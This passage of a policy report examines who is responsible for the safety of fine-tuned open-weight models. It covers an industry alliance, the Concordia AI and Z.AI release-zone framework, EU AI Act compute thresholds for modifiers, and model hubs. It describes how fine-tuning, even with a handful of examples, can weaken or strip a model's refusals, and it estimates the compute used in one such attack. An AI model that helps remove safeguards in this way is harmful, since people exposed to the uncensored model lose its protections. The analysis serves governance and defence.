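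SAFE could help alert the makers of derivatives to flaws, a problem the red-teaming competitions left unsolved. But the alliance can warn fine-tuners only if it knows who they are. Its website is aimed at security teams and organisations that build agents, and a hobbyist who uploads an adapter has no obvious reason to join. Confidentiality may encourage companies to admit mistakes, but it also keeps the details from everyone outside the exchange. The shared measures will therefore matter more to most fine-tuners than the reports, especially if software developers build them into common tools.

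The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. The framework covers only open models near the frontier of dangerous capabilities, to avoid burdening the rest of the open-model community. Models well below that frontier need only simplified tests and self-governance.

Under the framework, upstream developers of models within its scope should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. They should fine-tune the model themselves to find out the worst it could do, then place it in one of three zones. They may release a green model openly only if the risk would remain acceptable in uncensored versions too. They should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, and suspend the release of a red one. The framework's example of gradual release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected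 security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights last.

This approach does not depend on persuading fine-tuners, because they inherit whatever the upstream developer does before release. But it does little to prevent ordinary accidents. A customer service bot that gives bad advice about self-harm can do serious damage even if it was built on a model far less capable than those at the frontier.

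The framework recognises that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and it says that people who adapt models need their own safety processes. It also tells upstream developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data or method. Fine-tuners could adopt that rule without reading the rest of the framework, but nothing obliges them to. The framework also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. It is voluntary even for upstream developers, and a company under pressure from competitors has an incentive to interpret the zones generously.

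### What EU law asks of someone who modifies a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

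Fine-tuners often cannot find out how much compute it took to train the original model. They can instead use a figure of one-third of 10²³ FLOPs (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one-third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for a model with systemic risk.

Even the lower figure is enormous for a fine-tuner. It is slightly more than the 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs that it took to pretrain a whole Deep Ignorance model. In the main attack on those models, the researchers fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens, which at the same cost per token comes to

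8.32 × 6.86 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

A fine-tuner would have to do nearly 2,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. There is no published count of those who exceed it, but a hobbyist training an adapter or a company adapting a model to its customer records would be far below it. Almost all fine-tuners therefore have no duties as model providers under the Act. The Act's separate rules for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring depend on how the system is used, not on the amount of training.

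The amount of compute used is a reasonable way to identify people who have made a model much more capable, but not those who have damaged its refusals, since a handful of examples can be enough to do that. A lower compute threshold would cover many more fine-tuners but would not show which of them had been careless.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold may not have to test the model's safety. For most general-purpose models, the duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and a modifier has to meet them only for the modification. The Act requires safety evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports only for models with systemic risk. A company could therefore spend millions on adapting an ordinary model and meet all these duties without testing whether the model still refused harmful requests.

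### Whom each route reaches

| Route | Whom it reaches directly | Whose goodwill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research programmes | About a hundred people a summer | Applicants and volunteer mentors |
| Defaults | Everyone who uses the hub or software, unless they opt out | A few companies and software maintainers |
| Shared standards | Mainly upstream developers and corporate security teams | Every organisation that is supposed to follow them |
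| EU AI Act | Modifiers who use a very large amount of compute | Nobody's, if the authorities enforce it |

Defaults have the widest reach, and the few people who control them are much easier to persuade than hundreds of thousands of fine-tuners. But the people who control defaults have mixed incentives. A hub benefits when companies trust the models it hosts, but also when it has many uploads. If a test embarrasses popular uploaders, they may publish elsewhere. Volunteers who maintain training software may hesitate to add a feature that slows down every run.

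Governments could make the default compulsory by requiring large hubs to test popular derivatives and publish the results. Inspecting a few hubs would be far easier than inspecting every fine-tuner. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework also treats hubs as the natural place for controls once a developer has released the weights. Members of r/LocalLLaMA warn that if hubs remove models, people will get them from less trustworthy sources. Publishing test results gives people less reason to leave a hub than removing models would. It also fits the members' view that owners should decide, because the results would inform their choice.

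A test result could show people who download a fine-tuned model that its refusals are gone, even if the fine-tuner wrote nothing about safety. It would not make an unwilling fine-tuner restore the refusals.
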